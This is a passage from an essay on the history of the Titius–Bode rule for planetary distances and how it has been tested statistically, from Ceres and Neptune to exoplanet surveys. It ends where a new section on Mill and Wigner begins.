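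Mercury's residual is small only because the rule drops the doubling term for that planet. Halving Venus's 3 once more would put Mercury at 0.55 AU, 42 per cent too far from the Sun. Getting 0.4 requires a term of zero, which repeated halving never reaches, so modern versions of the formula, such as the one in the biography *Titius (Tietz), Johann Daniel*, set n to minus infinity for Mercury. But infinitely many whole numbers lie between minus infinity and Venus's 0. The values −1, −2, −3 and −4 give planets at 0.55, 0.475, 0.4375 and 0.41875 AU, and the rest give distances ever closer to 0.4. Anyone who takes the doubling seriously has to explain why there are no planets at any of these distances.

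The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss seems to have been the first to make this objection, in a letter of October 1802 to the astronomer Franz Xaver von Zach, which Humboldt quotes. Gauss wrote that there should be infinitely many terms between Mercury's and Venus's, and that nobody seemed to have noticed how badly the series failed at Mercury. He also complained that the rule, unlike a true law, fits most of the other planets only approximately, but this is too strict, because Kepler's third law is approximate as well. His point about Mercury is better because it concerns the shape of the formula, so better measurements could not remove it.

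The astronomer Johann Wurm had already tried to improve the constants by replacing 0.4 with 0.387 and 0.3 with 0.293. The formula then gave Mercury's distance exactly and Uranus's to within about 0.3 per cent. But it now placed Venus 6 per cent too close to the Sun, and it still implied infinitely many empty orbits between Venus and Mercury.

### Uranus

In 1781 William Herschel, an amateur astronomer in Bath, discovered Uranus with a telescope he had built. He was not looking for a planet, and the rule had no part in the discovery. Uranus turned out to orbit at 19.2 AU, close to the 19.6 AU that Titius's series gives for the next planet after Saturn.

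This was a novel prediction, because Titius could not have used Uranus to find the rule. The 2.1 per cent residual for Uranus is also smaller than the residuals for four of the six planets he did use, whereas a formula that merely fits its data usually does worse on new cases.

But the rule did not require a planet beyond Saturn. It gives a list of places, and the gap after Mars had already shown that a place could be vacant, so it would not have counted against the rule if Herschel had found nothing.

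Few astronomers took much notice of the rule before Uranus was discovered in 1781. Bode then pressed his colleagues to look for the planet the rule predicted at 2.8 AU. *John Couch Adams* (2020) describes how the discoveries of Uranus and then Ceres raised the rule from a curious finding to a "law".

### The search for the missing planet

The idea of a planet between Mars and Jupiter was much older than the rule. Craig (1992) quotes Kepler's 1596 remark that he had placed a new planet there, an idea he tried before settling on the nested solids. The rule gave the planet a specific distance from the Sun, from which Kepler's third law gave its period. According to United Service Magazine's *Story of the New Planet, Neptune*, a British account of 1847, Zach published an orbit in 1789 for the undiscovered planet. He put it 268 million miles from the Sun, or about 2.8 AU, with a period of 4 years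 and 9 months.

In 1800 a group of astronomers in Germany planned a systematic search. They wanted 24 observers, each of whom would check every visible star in one part of the zodiac, the band of sky in which the planets move. Whewell, who thought that surprising predictions could establish a theory, later wrote that the Germans had formed their associations "on the strength of this law". He also acknowledged that no theory explained the planets' distances.

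Giuseppe Piazzi found the object before the group could recruit him. On 1 January 1801, while measuring star positions in Palermo for a catalogue, he saw a faint point of light that moved over the following nights. He lost it when it drew too close to the Sun in the sky. Gauss calculated an orbit from Piazzi's few observations, and Zach used that orbit to find the object again. Piazzi named it Ceres. Its semi-major axis is 2.77 AU, about 1 per cent less than the 2.8 AU given by the rule.

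Piazzi was not following the rule when he discovered Ceres, although Krommydas and Scardigli (2025) write in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius–Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* that he was. This hardly affects the discovery's value as a test of the rule, because Bode and Zach had published the distance years earlier, and this time the rule's supporters had committed themselves to finding something there.

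In a dissertation of 1801, the year Ceres was discovered, the philosopher Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel proposed a different series for the planets, adapted from Plato: 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 16, 27. The series has a wide step between its fourth and fifth numbers, which correspond to Mars and Jupiter, and Craig quotes Hegel as concluding that no planet was missing there. Linda Hall Library's *Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel* defends him on the grounds that he was attacking the evidence for a missing planet. He was right that a person free to choose the series can create a gap or remove one. Still, Ceres orbits close to the distance that Titius's series gives for a planet between Mars and Jupiter, where Hegel's series has no term.

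More objects followed. Humboldt lists Pallas, which Wilhelm Olbers discovered in 1802, Juno (1804), Vesta (1807) and Astraea (1845). This was a problem for the rule, which gave one planet to each place. Only some of the new objects were close to the predicted distance. Pallas is at 2.77 AU and Juno at 2.67, but Vesta is at 2.36, so the rule's value is 19 per cent too large for it. Ceres was also tiny for a planet, with a diameter of about 1,000 kilometres, and Herschel proposed calling such objects asteroids.

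Olbers kept the rule intact by conjecturing, in a passage Humboldt quotes, that Ceres and Pallas were fragments of a single large planet destroyed by some natural force, and that astronomers would find more fragments in the same region. Astronomers did find more asteroids there, and in 1847 the United Service Magazine still treated the destroyed planet as very probable. Astronomers now think that the asteroids are material left over from the formation of the solar system and never belonged to one large planet. Butchart (2009), in *The expression that (nearly) explained the Universe*, mentions a milder defence of the rule, that this material would have formed a planet if Jupiter's gravity had not disrupted it. This defence keeps the rule's position at 2.8 AU, but it relies on a cause that is not part of the rule.

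### How Adams and Le Verrier used the rule

By the 1840s Uranus was departing from its calculated path, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Some suspected that the inverse-square law failed so far from the Sun. John Couch Adams in Cambridge and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris assumed that the law held and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They independently set out to calculate the unknown planet's position.

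Adams and Le Verrier could not easily work out the unknown planet's distance and mass together, because a heavy planet far away pulls on Uranus much as a lighter one nearby does. It helped to assume a distance and solve for the rest. *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune* explains that he began in 1843 with a circular orbit at twice Uranus's distance, about 38 AU, because Bode's law made this seem close to the truth. Le Verrier started from the same distance in June 1846 (Krajnović 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*).

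The motion of Uranus soon suggested that 38 AU was too far. When Adams allowed the unknown planet's orbit to be elongated, his calculations made it more elongated than he thought likely, and the theory still didn't match recent observations. Reducing the distance by a thirtieth lessened both problems, so he inferred that he should reduce it further. According to the magazine Astronomy (2022), Adams made six calculations, and all but the last used the rule's distance. Le Verrier's final orbit, published on 31 August 1846, had a semi-major axis of 36.2 AU. Both men were therefore moving away from the rule before anyone had knowingly seen the planet.

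MacTutor notes that the position Le Verrier gave in June was within 1 degree of one that Adams had calculated. The agreement impressed George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, who arranged a search from Cambridge. Because both men had taken the planet's distance from the Titius–Bode rule, their agreement was good evidence that neither had blundered in the mathematics but no evidence that the distance was right.

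### Why they still found Neptune

On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory received a letter from Le Verrier asking him to look for the planet. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while Heinrich d'Arrest checked them against a new chart, until they reached one that was not on it. According to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), the planet was 52 arcminutes from its predicted position, less than twice the Moon's apparent width. In June, Le Verrier had allowed for an error of about 10 degrees.

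Neptune is 30.1 AU from the Sun, well short of both 38.8 and 36.2 AU. The searchers could tolerate this error because they needed only the planet's direction, which they could estimate well from the timing of changes in Uranus's motion. Uranus travels faster than Neptune and overtook it in the early 1820s, so Neptune pulled Uranus forwards before then and backwards afterwards. From the date of this change, the searchers could tell roughly where in the sky the unknown planet was at the time, whatever its distance.

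The shape of the calculated orbit also compensated for its excessive size. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) points out that Adams's and Le Verrier's orbits were both wider and more elongated than Neptune's, and that both men gave the planet too much mass. The extra mass made up for some of the extra distance. Le Verrier's planet would have been closest to the Sun in about 1826, at 32.3 AU, and still about 33 AU away when Galle looked for Neptune. At its closest it would have moved about 2.07 degrees a year, compared with Neptune's 2.18, so the two would have stayed near each other in the sky for several decades. They would eventually have separated, because Le Verrier's planet would have taken 217 years to orbit the Sun, and Neptune takes 165.

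The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident" because the predicted distance was wrong. Physics Today's *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* describes the transatlantic controversy he started, and suggests that some American scientists saw it as a chance to raise their country's scientific standing. Peirce was right that the calculated orbits were not Neptune's. But he went too far if he meant that predicting the planet's position was just luck, since Neptune's pull on Uranus contained information about Neptune's direction. Getting within 1 degree took more luck. Krajnović reports that Adams's various predictions spanned more than 20 degrees.

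### What astronomers made of the miss

The rule overestimates Neptune's distance from the Sun by 29 per cent, almost six times its largest error for any planet known earlier. Wurm's version predicts 37.9 AU, which is only slightly closer. Humboldt wrote that Neptune was much too near to Uranus and made the defect in the progression "strikingly evident".

The United Service Magazine was more forgiving in 1847. It conceded that no physical theory supported the rule and that Neptune fell well short of the predicted distance, but thought it too harsh to speak of "an utter failure", because the rule had supplied the distance that led to Neptune's discovery. Its table included a "hypothetic planet" at the next place, 77.2 AU. The magazine also noticed that Neptune's period seemed to be about twice that of Uranus, and offered this as a sign that some order remained. The ratio is close to 2, but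 the rule requires about 2.8 for those two planets, so the magazine had replaced the old pattern with a new one.

The rule remained in books. A later handbook by Chambers printed it with Neptune's true distance of 300.37 next to the rule's prediction of 388, on a scale where the Earth's distance is 10. The rule was losing its authority by then. Ashworth writes in *Johann Bode* that astronomers now regard it as just an interesting coincidence.

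Astronomers had treated Newton's law differently when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. Adams wrote that the law of gravitation was too firmly established to give up until every other explanation had failed, and he expected the discrepancies to end up confirming it. The difference in treatment was reasonable because Newton's theory allowed him to calculate what sort of planet would cause the discrepancies and where to look for it. Nobody could use the Titius–Bode rule to calculate what might have moved Neptune almost 9 AU inwards. A supporter of the rule could still suppose that something had, but this gave astronomers nothing further to check.

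### Giving Neptune's place to Pluto

In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto, whose semi-major axis is 39.5 AU. York University's *Bode's (Titius') Law (1772)* notes that the rule's distance for Neptune seems to fit Pluto. If one leaves out Neptune and puts Pluto in its place, the residual falls from 29 per cent to less than 2 per cent, and the rule looks almost as good as it did in 1845. Watkins lists "Neptune/Pluto" as a single entry at 39 AU. Butchart keeps the planets in order, so the rule fails for both Neptune and Pluto, whose predicted distance is then 77.2 AU.

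Skipping Neptune is hard to justify, because the only reason to do so is that it doesn't fit. Neptune has nearly 8,000 times the mass of Pluto, so a rule about where planets orbit should apply to Neptune if it applies to either of them. The rule could have failed at the vacant place after Mars if astronomers had looked there and found nothing. But a skipped planet cannot count against the rule, and with enough such exceptions any series would fit.

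Pluto's distance also has a better explanation in Neptune's gravity, which keeps Pluto completing two orbits for every three of Neptune's. By Kepler's third law, Pluto's distance must then be Neptune's 30.1 AU multiplied by (3/2)^(2/3), or 1.31, which gives 39.4 AU. Since Pluto's distance depends on Neptune's, it makes little sense to credit it to a rule that leaves Neptune out.

Pluto belongs to the Kuiper belt, a broad region of small icy bodies beyond Neptune, and astronomers no longer count it as a planet. Pluto and Ceres can support the rule only if it covers bodies smaller than planets, but it would then also have to account for thousands of others. One of these is Eris, which is more massive than Pluto and orbits at about 68 AU, where the rule predicts no body.

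## Whether planetary spacing follows any rule beyond chance

The Titius–Bode rule fails at Neptune, but the planets may still follow a looser pattern. If we count Ceres, each orbit from Mercury to Neptune is about 1.4 to 2 times as wide as the one inside it. The planets' distances therefore roughly form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the same multiple of the one before. This regularity could be real even if Titius's constants are wrong, or it could be one that most random sets of planets would show.

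### Testing a pattern found after the fact

Researchers can test a pattern that was built to fit known data by comparing it with a null model, as Schuster did for spectral lines. They generate many random planetary systems, fit a rule of the same type to each, and count how many fit at least as well as the Solar System. The random systems must also be allowed a vacant place and an exception like the one for Mercury, since many of them would fit better with these allowances too.

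The result depends on what counts as random. Suppose a null model places nine planets between 0.2 and 50 AU from the Sun. If every distance is equally likely, each planet has a 1.6 per cent chance of being no farther out than the Earth, and only about one system in 3,000 has three such planets, as ours does. A log-uniform distribution instead makes a planet as likely to be between 1 and 2 AU as between 10 and 20. Each planet's chance is then 29 per cent, and three such planets are not unusual. Any rule that puts several planets near the Sun would therefore look impressive against the uniform distribution but not against the log-uniform one.

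### Good's ratio and Efron's

In 1969 the statistician I. J. Good used the log-uniform distribution as the null model and calculated a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed distances if the rule is real divided by their probability under the null model. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) reports that he included the asteroid belt, left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and guessed that a factor of 5 was a fair penalty for the omissions. He still got a ratio between 300 and 700 in favour of the rule. For someone who had put the odds against the rule at 1,000 to 1, a ratio of 500 would bring them down to 2 to 1.

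Bradley Efron replied in 1971 that fitting a curve with three constants and an uncertain form to ten points, with three exceptions, takes a statistician "to the far edge of the known world". He objected above all to Good's null model. The gaps between neighbouring planets mostly widen outwards, from 0.28 AU between Venus and the Earth to almost 10 AU between Saturn and Uranus, so Efron allowed only random systems in which every gap is wider than the one inside it. When he repeated Good's calculation with this restriction, the ratio fell to 8:5, or 1.6. In 1988 Bruce Conway and Richard Zelenka left out only Pluto, calculated the penalty instead of guessing it, and got a ratio of about 1.

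Good and Efron reached different results because they treated the widening gaps between planets differently. The Titius–Bode rule implies that the gaps widen, because its doubling term soon outgrows its constant term. Good's null model produces widening gaps only by chance, so they count in the rule's favour, but Efron's produces them in every random system, so they don't. Hayes and Tremaine found that only 0.4 per cent of log-uniform systems of nine planets, or 1 in 250, have gaps that widen all the way out. Keeping only those systems makes each of them 250 times as probable, so Good's ratio should fall by about that factor. Efron's change cut it by a factor of roughly 190 to 440, although Good used seven bodies, not nine.

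Hayes and Tremaine reject Efron's null model, which assumes that the gaps between planets widen with distance from the Sun, because nobody has given a physical reason for the widening. They have a point, since Efron took the assumption from the rule he was testing. The planets don't quite fit it either, because the gap between Mercury and Venus is wider than the gap between Venus and the Earth. Efron's calculation is still informative, because it suggests that if we assume the gaps widen, the exact doubling adds almost no evidence for the rule.

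*Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition*, a column on statistics, describes an informal test from 2003 in which its author and a colleague tried fitting rules like Titius–Bode to short sequences of numbers. By choosing the constants to suit each sequence, they got extremely good fits for some sequences without erratic jumps.

### Random systems that could survive

Hayes and Tremaine based their own null model on physics. Planets that orbit too close together disturb each other until they collide or one of them is thrown out, so many random systems could not last. The two researchers removed such systems before making the comparison:

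1. They drew nine distances at random from a log-uniform distribution between 0.2 and 50 AU.
2. They gave each planet an exclusion zone extending k Hill radii to either side. The Hill radius is roughly the distance within which a planet's gravity outweighs the Sun's. It equals r·(P/3S)^(1/3), where r is the planet's distance from the Sun, P its mass and S the Sun's mass.
3. They discarded every system in which neighbouring zones overlapped, and continued until they had 4,096 systems for each version of the condition.
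4. They fitted the formula a + b·cⁱ to each system, where i is the planet's place in the sequence. They repeated the fit for every way of leaving out up to three planets, and then did it all again with a vacant place in the widest gap. This made 260 fits per system.

Earth's Hill radius is 0.01 AU and Jupiter's is about 0.36 AU. About half of the random systems passed with k = 1, about 1 in 19 with k = 4, and 1 in 2,820 with k = 8. Other versions used equal masses, elongated orbits or a minimum ratio between neighbouring periods.

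Without a vacant place, between 15 and 70 per cent of the random systems fitted better than the Solar System, depending on the stability condition and the number of planets left out. With a vacancy, the share fell to about 4 per cent in the most favourable case. Hayes and Tremaine used a formula of Efron's to convert these shares into likelihood ratios, which were no more than about 5. When they counted the asteroid belt as a planet and allowed no exceptions, the ratio was between 1 and 8.

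The Solar System fit best when Hayes and Tremaine allowed all the traditional exceptions, leaving a vacancy after Mars and omitting Mercury, Neptune and Pluto. The best fit was then 0.450 + 0.132 × 2.032ⁱ, close to Titius's rule, which is 0.4 + 0.15 × 2ⁱ in this numbering. Random systems with as many exceptions had an average misfit 10 to 30 times as large. Hayes and Tremaine argue that this advantage is unfair, because astronomers had chosen these kinds of exceptions to suit the Solar System. They expect the advantage to disappear under other rules for exceptions, but they didn't test any. One of their results does support this expectation. When they left one planet out of a random system, omitting the innermost or the outermost most often gave the best fit, so the trouble with Mercury and Pluto is what one would expect of an accidental pattern.

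They also found that the random systems fitted better under stricter stability conditions. However, the result for the strictest condition, k = 8, proves little because that condition would have discarded the Solar System, where Jupiter and Saturn are separated by only about 5.5 times the sum of their Hill radii.

### Why the spacing is roughly geometric

A planet's Hill radius is proportional to its distance from the Sun, so for planets of equal mass the exclusion zones widen outwards. Suppose each zone extends a fraction V of the planet's distance to either side, and the planets are packed so tightly that neighbouring zones touch. If one planet is at r and the next at r′, then

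r(1 + V) = r′(1 − V), so r′/r = (1 + V)/(1 − V)

The ratio is the same for every pair, so the sequence is exactly geometric. The ratio is 1.67 for V = 1/4 and 2 for V = 1/3. With looser packing or unequal masses, the spacing is only roughly geometric.

This mechanism seems to shape real systems. *Carving Out the Inner Edge of the Period Ratio Distribution* (2025) tests it on planets around other stars. The researchers generated random three-planet systems and kept each one with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being stable. They then compared the period ratios of neighbouring planets in these systems with those of 73 closely spaced pairs of real planets. The two sets did not differ significantly on a standard statistical test. This is good evidence that instability removes the closest pairs, but it doesn't explain how far apart the remaining planets are.

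François Graner and Bérengère Dubrulle gave a more abstract explanation in a 1994 paper subtitled "Scale invariance explains everything". They argued that rules of the Titius–Bode type follow if the disc of gas and dust that formed the planets was scale-invariant, meaning that no length in it was special. In a simple version of the argument, a planet's distance r determines the next planet's distance, f(r). If no length is special, doubling every distance must leave the relation unchanged, so f(2r) = 2f(r), and the same must hold for any other factor. Only f(r) = K·r, where K is a constant, satisfies this, so the distances form a geometric sequence.

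The argument applies to so many processes that a geometric sequence is little evidence of which one produced it. It also leaves K undetermined, and it conflicts with Titius's 0.4 AU, which is a special length. Stability doesn't determine the constants either, because the fraction V depends on the planets' masses and on how long the system has to last. Hayes and Tremaine cite simulations by John Chambers and colleagues in which no spacing kept three or more planets stable forever, although wider spacing delayed instability enormously. In Hayes and Tremaine's own random systems with no planets left out, the fitted multiplier c was usually between 1.5 and 1.8, so stability doesn't favour a multiplier of 2.

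Even the geometric form may depend on how a system starts. In a model that Jacques Laskar published in 2000, small bodies merge until no more close encounters are possible. According to Krommydas and Scardigli's summary, the final orbital distances form a geometric progression if the starting disc's density falls as r^(−3/2), but their square roots are evenly spaced if the density is uniform. Stability and scale invariance can therefore explain why a looser rule often works, but neither produces the doubling in Titius's rule.

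### Searching for predicted exoplanets

Exoplanets, the planets of other stars, provide many more systems for testing the looser rule. Researchers usually write it in terms of periods, which they can measure better than distances:

Pₙ = P₀·αⁿ

Here P₀ is the period of the innermost planet and α is the ratio of each period to the previous one. By Kepler's third law, if the ratio between successive periods is constant, so is the ratio between successive distances. This generalised rule has two free constants, and Titius's had three.

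Bovaird and Lineweaver (2013), in *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation*, fitted the relation to 68 systems with at least four planets, most of them candidates found by the Kepler space telescope. Among the 31 systems that seemed most complete, 26 fitted better than the Solar System, three about as well and two worse. The way they selected these systems weakens the result. They judged a system complete if it had no room for another planet, and in 22 of the 31 cases they used only the part of a larger system that met this condition. The gaps therefore had to be fairly narrow, while instability stops them from being very narrow, so they were likely to look even.

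Bovaird and Lineweaver then predicted 141 unseen planets. They put 73 in gaps between known planets, wherever this improved the fit most per added planet, and 68 beyond the outermost known planets. Their method always chose the right gap when they removed one planet from a system that seemed complete. But when they removed every possible pair of planets in turn from the Solar System, it restored the complete system only 38 per cent of the time.

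Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched data from the Kepler telescope for 97 of the planets the rule predicted. The telescope detects a planet by the slight dimming of its star when the planet passes in front. Huang and Bakos found five candidates near the predicted orbital periods. They also found one the rule had not predicted, and including it made the rule fit that planetary system much worse.

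Most of the 97 predicted planets would have been undetectable even if they existed, so finding only five does not by itself refute the predictions. Some would have orbits too tilted to cross the star as seen from the Earth, and others would be too small. After allowing for both, Huang and Bakos expected about 15 detections on one assumption about planet sizes and 10 on another. By a rough calculation, chance would produce five or fewer about 0.3 per cent of the time if the expected number was 15, and about 7 per cent if it was 10. The strength of the evidence against the predictions therefore depends heavily on how common very small planets are, which astronomers were unsure about.

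The result is clearer for the crowded systems that fitted badly. Bovaird and Lineweaver had predicted 20 more planets in these systems, including those beyond the outermost known planet. Huang and Bakos expected to detect about four of them and found none. They concluded that missing planets cannot explain the uneven spacing. They put the discrepancy at more than 20 standard deviations, but that figure accounts only for uncertainty about how the orbits are tilted. Even if the predicted planets existed, a search expected to detect four would detect none about once in 60 tries.

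Not all five successes are strong evidence for the rule. In the system KOI-1952, the rule predicted planets with periods of 13 ± 2 and 19 ± 2 days, between known planets at 8.0 and 27.7 days. These ranges cover about two fifths of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Huang and Bakos found a candidate at 13.3 days, which fits the prediction well, but a planet placed in the gap at random would often have matched too.

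Huang and Bakos also used a test that did not depend on their detections. They compared the ratios between neighbouring planets' orbital periods in systems that already fitted the rule well with those in badly fitting systems after adding the predicted planets. They reasoned that the two sets of ratios should look alike if the added planets were real. The sets were very different, and the systems with added planets had too many ratios near 3:2. But the two groups may have differed anyway, because Bovaird and Lineweaver had separated them by how well they fitted the rule.

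A follow-up paper, *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions* (2014), used orbital tilts to choose which newly predicted planets to look for first.

### Predicting known planets

Astronomers can also test the rule on planets they have already found. In *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications*, Lara, Cordero-Tercero and Allen (2020) took 27 systems with at least five planets and fitted the generalised rule to the first four discovered in each, or to the four with the shortest periods if all the planets were announced together. They added vacant places until the fit was as good as for the planets Titius knew, then checked the predictions against the remaining planets. They counted a system as a success if the predicted periods were within 32 per cent of the real ones and the vacancies stayed in the same places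 as more planets were added to the fit. By this standard, the rule succeeded in 21 of the 27 systems, or 78 per cent.

The 32 per cent tolerance is generous. If two neighbouring predicted periods differ by less than a factor of 1.94, every period between them is within 32 per cent of one or the other. The predicted periods were this close together in 18 of the 21 successful systems. The average error was much smaller, at 9.8 per cent. But in a typical successful system, neighbouring predicted periods differed by a factor of 1.6, so a period placed at random between two of them would miss the nearer one by about 12 per cent on average.

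The requirement that vacancies stay in place is harder to meet by chance. Lara and colleagues applied the same method to 900 random systems, and even those whose periods came from an exponentially increasing distribution succeeded only 26 per cent of the time. They conclude that the periods of planets in a real system are not independent. This seems right, but they drew each random period independently and did not remove unstable systems, so stability alone might account for much of the difference between 26 and 78 per cent.

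### The case for a generalised rule

Krommydas and Scardigli make the strongest claims for the generalised rule. They examined 32 systems, including our own, with at least five planets around a single star. They measured the fit with R², the share of variation in the logarithms of the orbital periods that a straight line accounts for. R² was at least 0.95 in 25 systems and above 0.98 in half of them. The average was 0.966, compared with 0.905 for 4,000 random systems.

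The random systems' high average shows that an R² of 0.9 is weak evidence of a spacing rule. Periods sorted from shortest to longest always rise, and a straight line captures much of that rise. Krommydas and Scardigli also chose a null model that is easy to beat. They drew the periods uniformly between zero and a maximum, which crowds most of them near the top on a logarithmic scale and bends the line. A log-uniform distribution like Good's would have given straighter lines, and removing unstable systems would have straightened them further.

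A formula can have a high R² and still give large errors. Krommydas and Scardigli fitted the formula 0.21363 × 1.711ⁿ AU to distances in the Solar System, with n running from 1 for Mercury to 10 for Pluto, and obtained an R² of 0.993. The table shows the distances this formula gives, with the residuals from Titius's rule for comparison.

| Body | Generalised rule (AU) | Measured (AU) | Residual | Residual from Titius's rule |
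|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.37 | 0.387 | −6% | +3% |
| Venus | 0.63 | 0.723 | −13% | −3% |
| Earth | 1.07 | 1.000 | +7% | 0 |
| Mars | 1.83 | 1.524 | +20% | +5% |
| Ceres | 3.13 | 2.77 | +13% | +1% |
| Jupiter | 5.36 | 5.203 | +3% | −0.1% |
| Saturn | 9.17 | 9.54 | −4% | +5% |
| Uranus | 15.7 | 19.2 | −18% | +2% |
| Neptune | 26.8 | 30.07 | −11% | +29% |
| Pluto | 45.9 | 39.5 | +16% | +95% |

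The generalised rule needs no exception for Mercury and doesn't fail at Neptune. But it is much less accurate than Titius's rule for most of the bodies that the older rule fits. With the same constants, an astronomer who used the generalised rule in 1800 to look for a planet between Mars and Jupiter would have expected one at 3.1 AU.

The rule extends loosely to the large moons of Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus, which are also spaced roughly geometrically. Each orbit is on average about 1.73, 1.60 and 1.47 times as wide as the one inside it, respectively. Krommydas and Scardigli accept that randomly generated systems fit the rule about as well as the Solar System does once the unstable ones are removed. They take this as a sign that a physical mechanism lies behind the rule. That is reasonable, because the rule is hard to dismiss as numerology if instability keeps producing the same kind of spacing.

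Only the form of the rule applies to other planetary systems, because each system needs its own two constants, and these vary widely. In the fits by Lara and colleagues, each period is about 1.3 times the previous one in Kepler-444 and 4.4 times in 55 Cancri, counting positions with no known planet. Krommydas and Scardigli compare the state of the rule to that of atomic spectra after Balmer's work. This overstates the rule's success, because Rydberg could use one constant for all the elements he studied, while no constant is common to all planetary systems. The ratio within a system may also change over time. *Evolution of Mean Orbital Spacing in Planetary and Satellite Systems* (2026) considers how tides and gas drag alter a system's average spacing.

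Allowing vacant places also makes a rule easier to fit. Hayes and Tremaine found that adding one improved the fit in about 65 per cent of their random systems. Kepler-186 has a wide gap between its fourth planet, with a period of about 22 days, and its fifth, at 130 days. Krommydas and Scardigli add one planet there, with a period of 56 days. Lara and colleagues instead leave two vacant places, at about 41 and 75 days in their first fit. Both groups use the same generalised rule, which doesn't specify how many planets belong in a gap.

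Researchers continue to propose other patterns. Foerster and LeBohec (2025), in *Resolution-Scale Relativity signatures in the orbital periods of extra-solar planetary systems*, look for signs of an unconventional physical theory in the periods. *Kepler's Platonic Model and Its Application to Exoplanetary Systems* (2025) returns to Kepler's nested solids and reports that several exoplanet systems match them more closely than the six planets for which Kepler devised the model. The fit is best for systems with three or four planets and worse for those with five or six, as one would expect if the matches were accidental.

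## Which features separated the vindicated formulas from the failed one

Nobody could derive Kepler's third law before 1687 or Balmer's formula before 1913, and nobody has derived the Titius–Bode rule at all. Anyone deciding how far to trust these formulas had only the formulas and the measurements to go on. Five features of that evidence might have helped:

1. The residuals are no larger than the measurement errors.
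2. The formula has few free constants for the number of measurements.
3. It makes novel predictions that turn out to be right.
4. It transfers to other systems, with constants that stay fixed or vary in an orderly way.
5. It describes how things behave, rather than how they happen to be arranged.

The table applies these features to what people knew just before Newton's derivation, just before Bohr's, and just before the discovery of Neptune.

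| Feature | Kepler's third law | Balmer's formula, with Rydberg's extension | Titius–Bode rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals within measurement error | Roughly | Yes for hydrogen, no for other elements | No |
| Few free constants | Two for six planets | One for hydrogen, shared with other elements | Three, plus an exception for Mercury, for eight bodies |
| Successful novel predictions | Yes (Jupiter's moons) | Yes (ultraviolet and infrared lines, gallium) | Yes (Uranus, Ceres) |
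| Transfer | Yes, with the same exponent | Yes, with the same R | Poor |
| Behaviour, not arrangement | Yes | Yes | No |

### Residuals and free constants

The size of a formula's residuals means little unless it is compared with the measurement error. Wigner (1960), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, notes that Newton could verify his law of gravitation only to about 4 per cent, though it later proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Before Neptune was discovered, the Titius–Bode rule was also accurate to about 4 per cent, but its largest errors were about ten times what measurement error could explain.

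A formula can also have nearly the right form even if it misses by more than the measurement error. Rydberg's formula misses lithium's first two principal lines by about 3 Å, far more than spectroscopists' errors, but its residuals shrink along the series, to 0.2 Å or less for the fourth and fifth lines. This suggests that the formula becomes exact in some limit. The Titius–Bode residuals show no such trend. They are 5 per cent for Mars, almost nothing for Jupiter and 5 per cent again for Saturn.

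Counting constants does little to separate Kepler's third law from the Titius–Bode rule. Kepler's law used two constants to fit six planets, which left four checks. After astronomers found Uranus and Ceres, the Titius–Bode rule had three constants and a special value for Mercury to fit eight bodies, which also left four. Kepler's law passed its checks to within about the accuracy of the data, and the Titius–Bode rule did not. Four of Jupiter's moons provided three more checks of Kepler's law, because fitting them required only one new constant.

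### Why two successful predictions were not enough

Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, considered it inadequate, for logical reasons, to define confirmation by saying that each successful prediction confirms a hypothesis and each failed one counts against it. The Titius–Bode rule shows a practical difficulty with this definition. By that standard, the rule had an excellent record in 1845, because it had correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and Ceres.

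These successes are decent evidence for some pattern in the planets' spacing, though not necessarily for Titius's doubling. Suppose that a planet beyond Saturn could have been anywhere from 1.4 to 2.5 times as far out as Saturn, and another anywhere between Mars and Jupiter, with equal ratios of distance equally likely. The chance of both falling within 5 per cent of the rule's values is then about 1 in 70.

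Assuming only that the planets' distances from the Sun grow by roughly equal ratios would have predicted Ceres and Uranus nearly as well as the Titius–Bode rule did. The geometric mean of Mars's and Jupiter's distances is 2.82 AU, while the rule gives 2.8 AU and Ceres is at 2.77 AU. Applying the ratio between Jupiter's and Saturn's distances once more puts the next planet at 17.5 AU, about 9 per cent short of Uranus. The rule was more accurate for Uranus, but the two discoveries mostly supported the roughly geometric spacing, which the stability of orbits can explain.

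The Paschen lines were a harder test because Balmer's generalisation and the reciprocal formula gave different predictions for them. Jupiter's moons likewise distinguished the third law from a simple proportionality between period and distance. A novel prediction is strong evidence when the likely alternatives predict something else, but the discovery of Ceres did little to rule out alternatives to the Titius–Bode rule.

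### Transfer before any theory

Kepler extended the third law to Jupiter's moons, though "in a loose manner", as Whewell puts it. Rydberg used the same constant, R, for every element he studied. Neither man had a correct theory of why this worked.

An astronomer in 1845 could have seen that the Titius–Bode rule had, at best, transferred to one small system and failed in another. Around 1830 James Challis tried to extend it to the moons of Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus, but the American astronomer Daniel Kirkwood later judged the agreement far from exact. In *On Certain Harmonies of the Solar System* (1864), Kirkwood also quotes figures from Humboldt that give the gaps between Jupiter's four moons as 3.6, 5.7 and 11.6 in the same unit, which is fairly close to doubling. But Kirkwood's distances for Saturn's five inner moons give gaps that grow by factors of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8.

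Transfer to new systems matters because it shows which circumstances don't affect a rule. Wigner gives the example of Galileo's discovery that two heavy objects dropped together from the same height land together. This holds in Pisa or elsewhere, in rain or sunshine, and no matter who drops them. Wigner argues that physics would be impossible if every regularity depended on too many such details. A rule that has held in only one system could depend on any detail of that system.

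### Mill and Wigner on laws and arrangements

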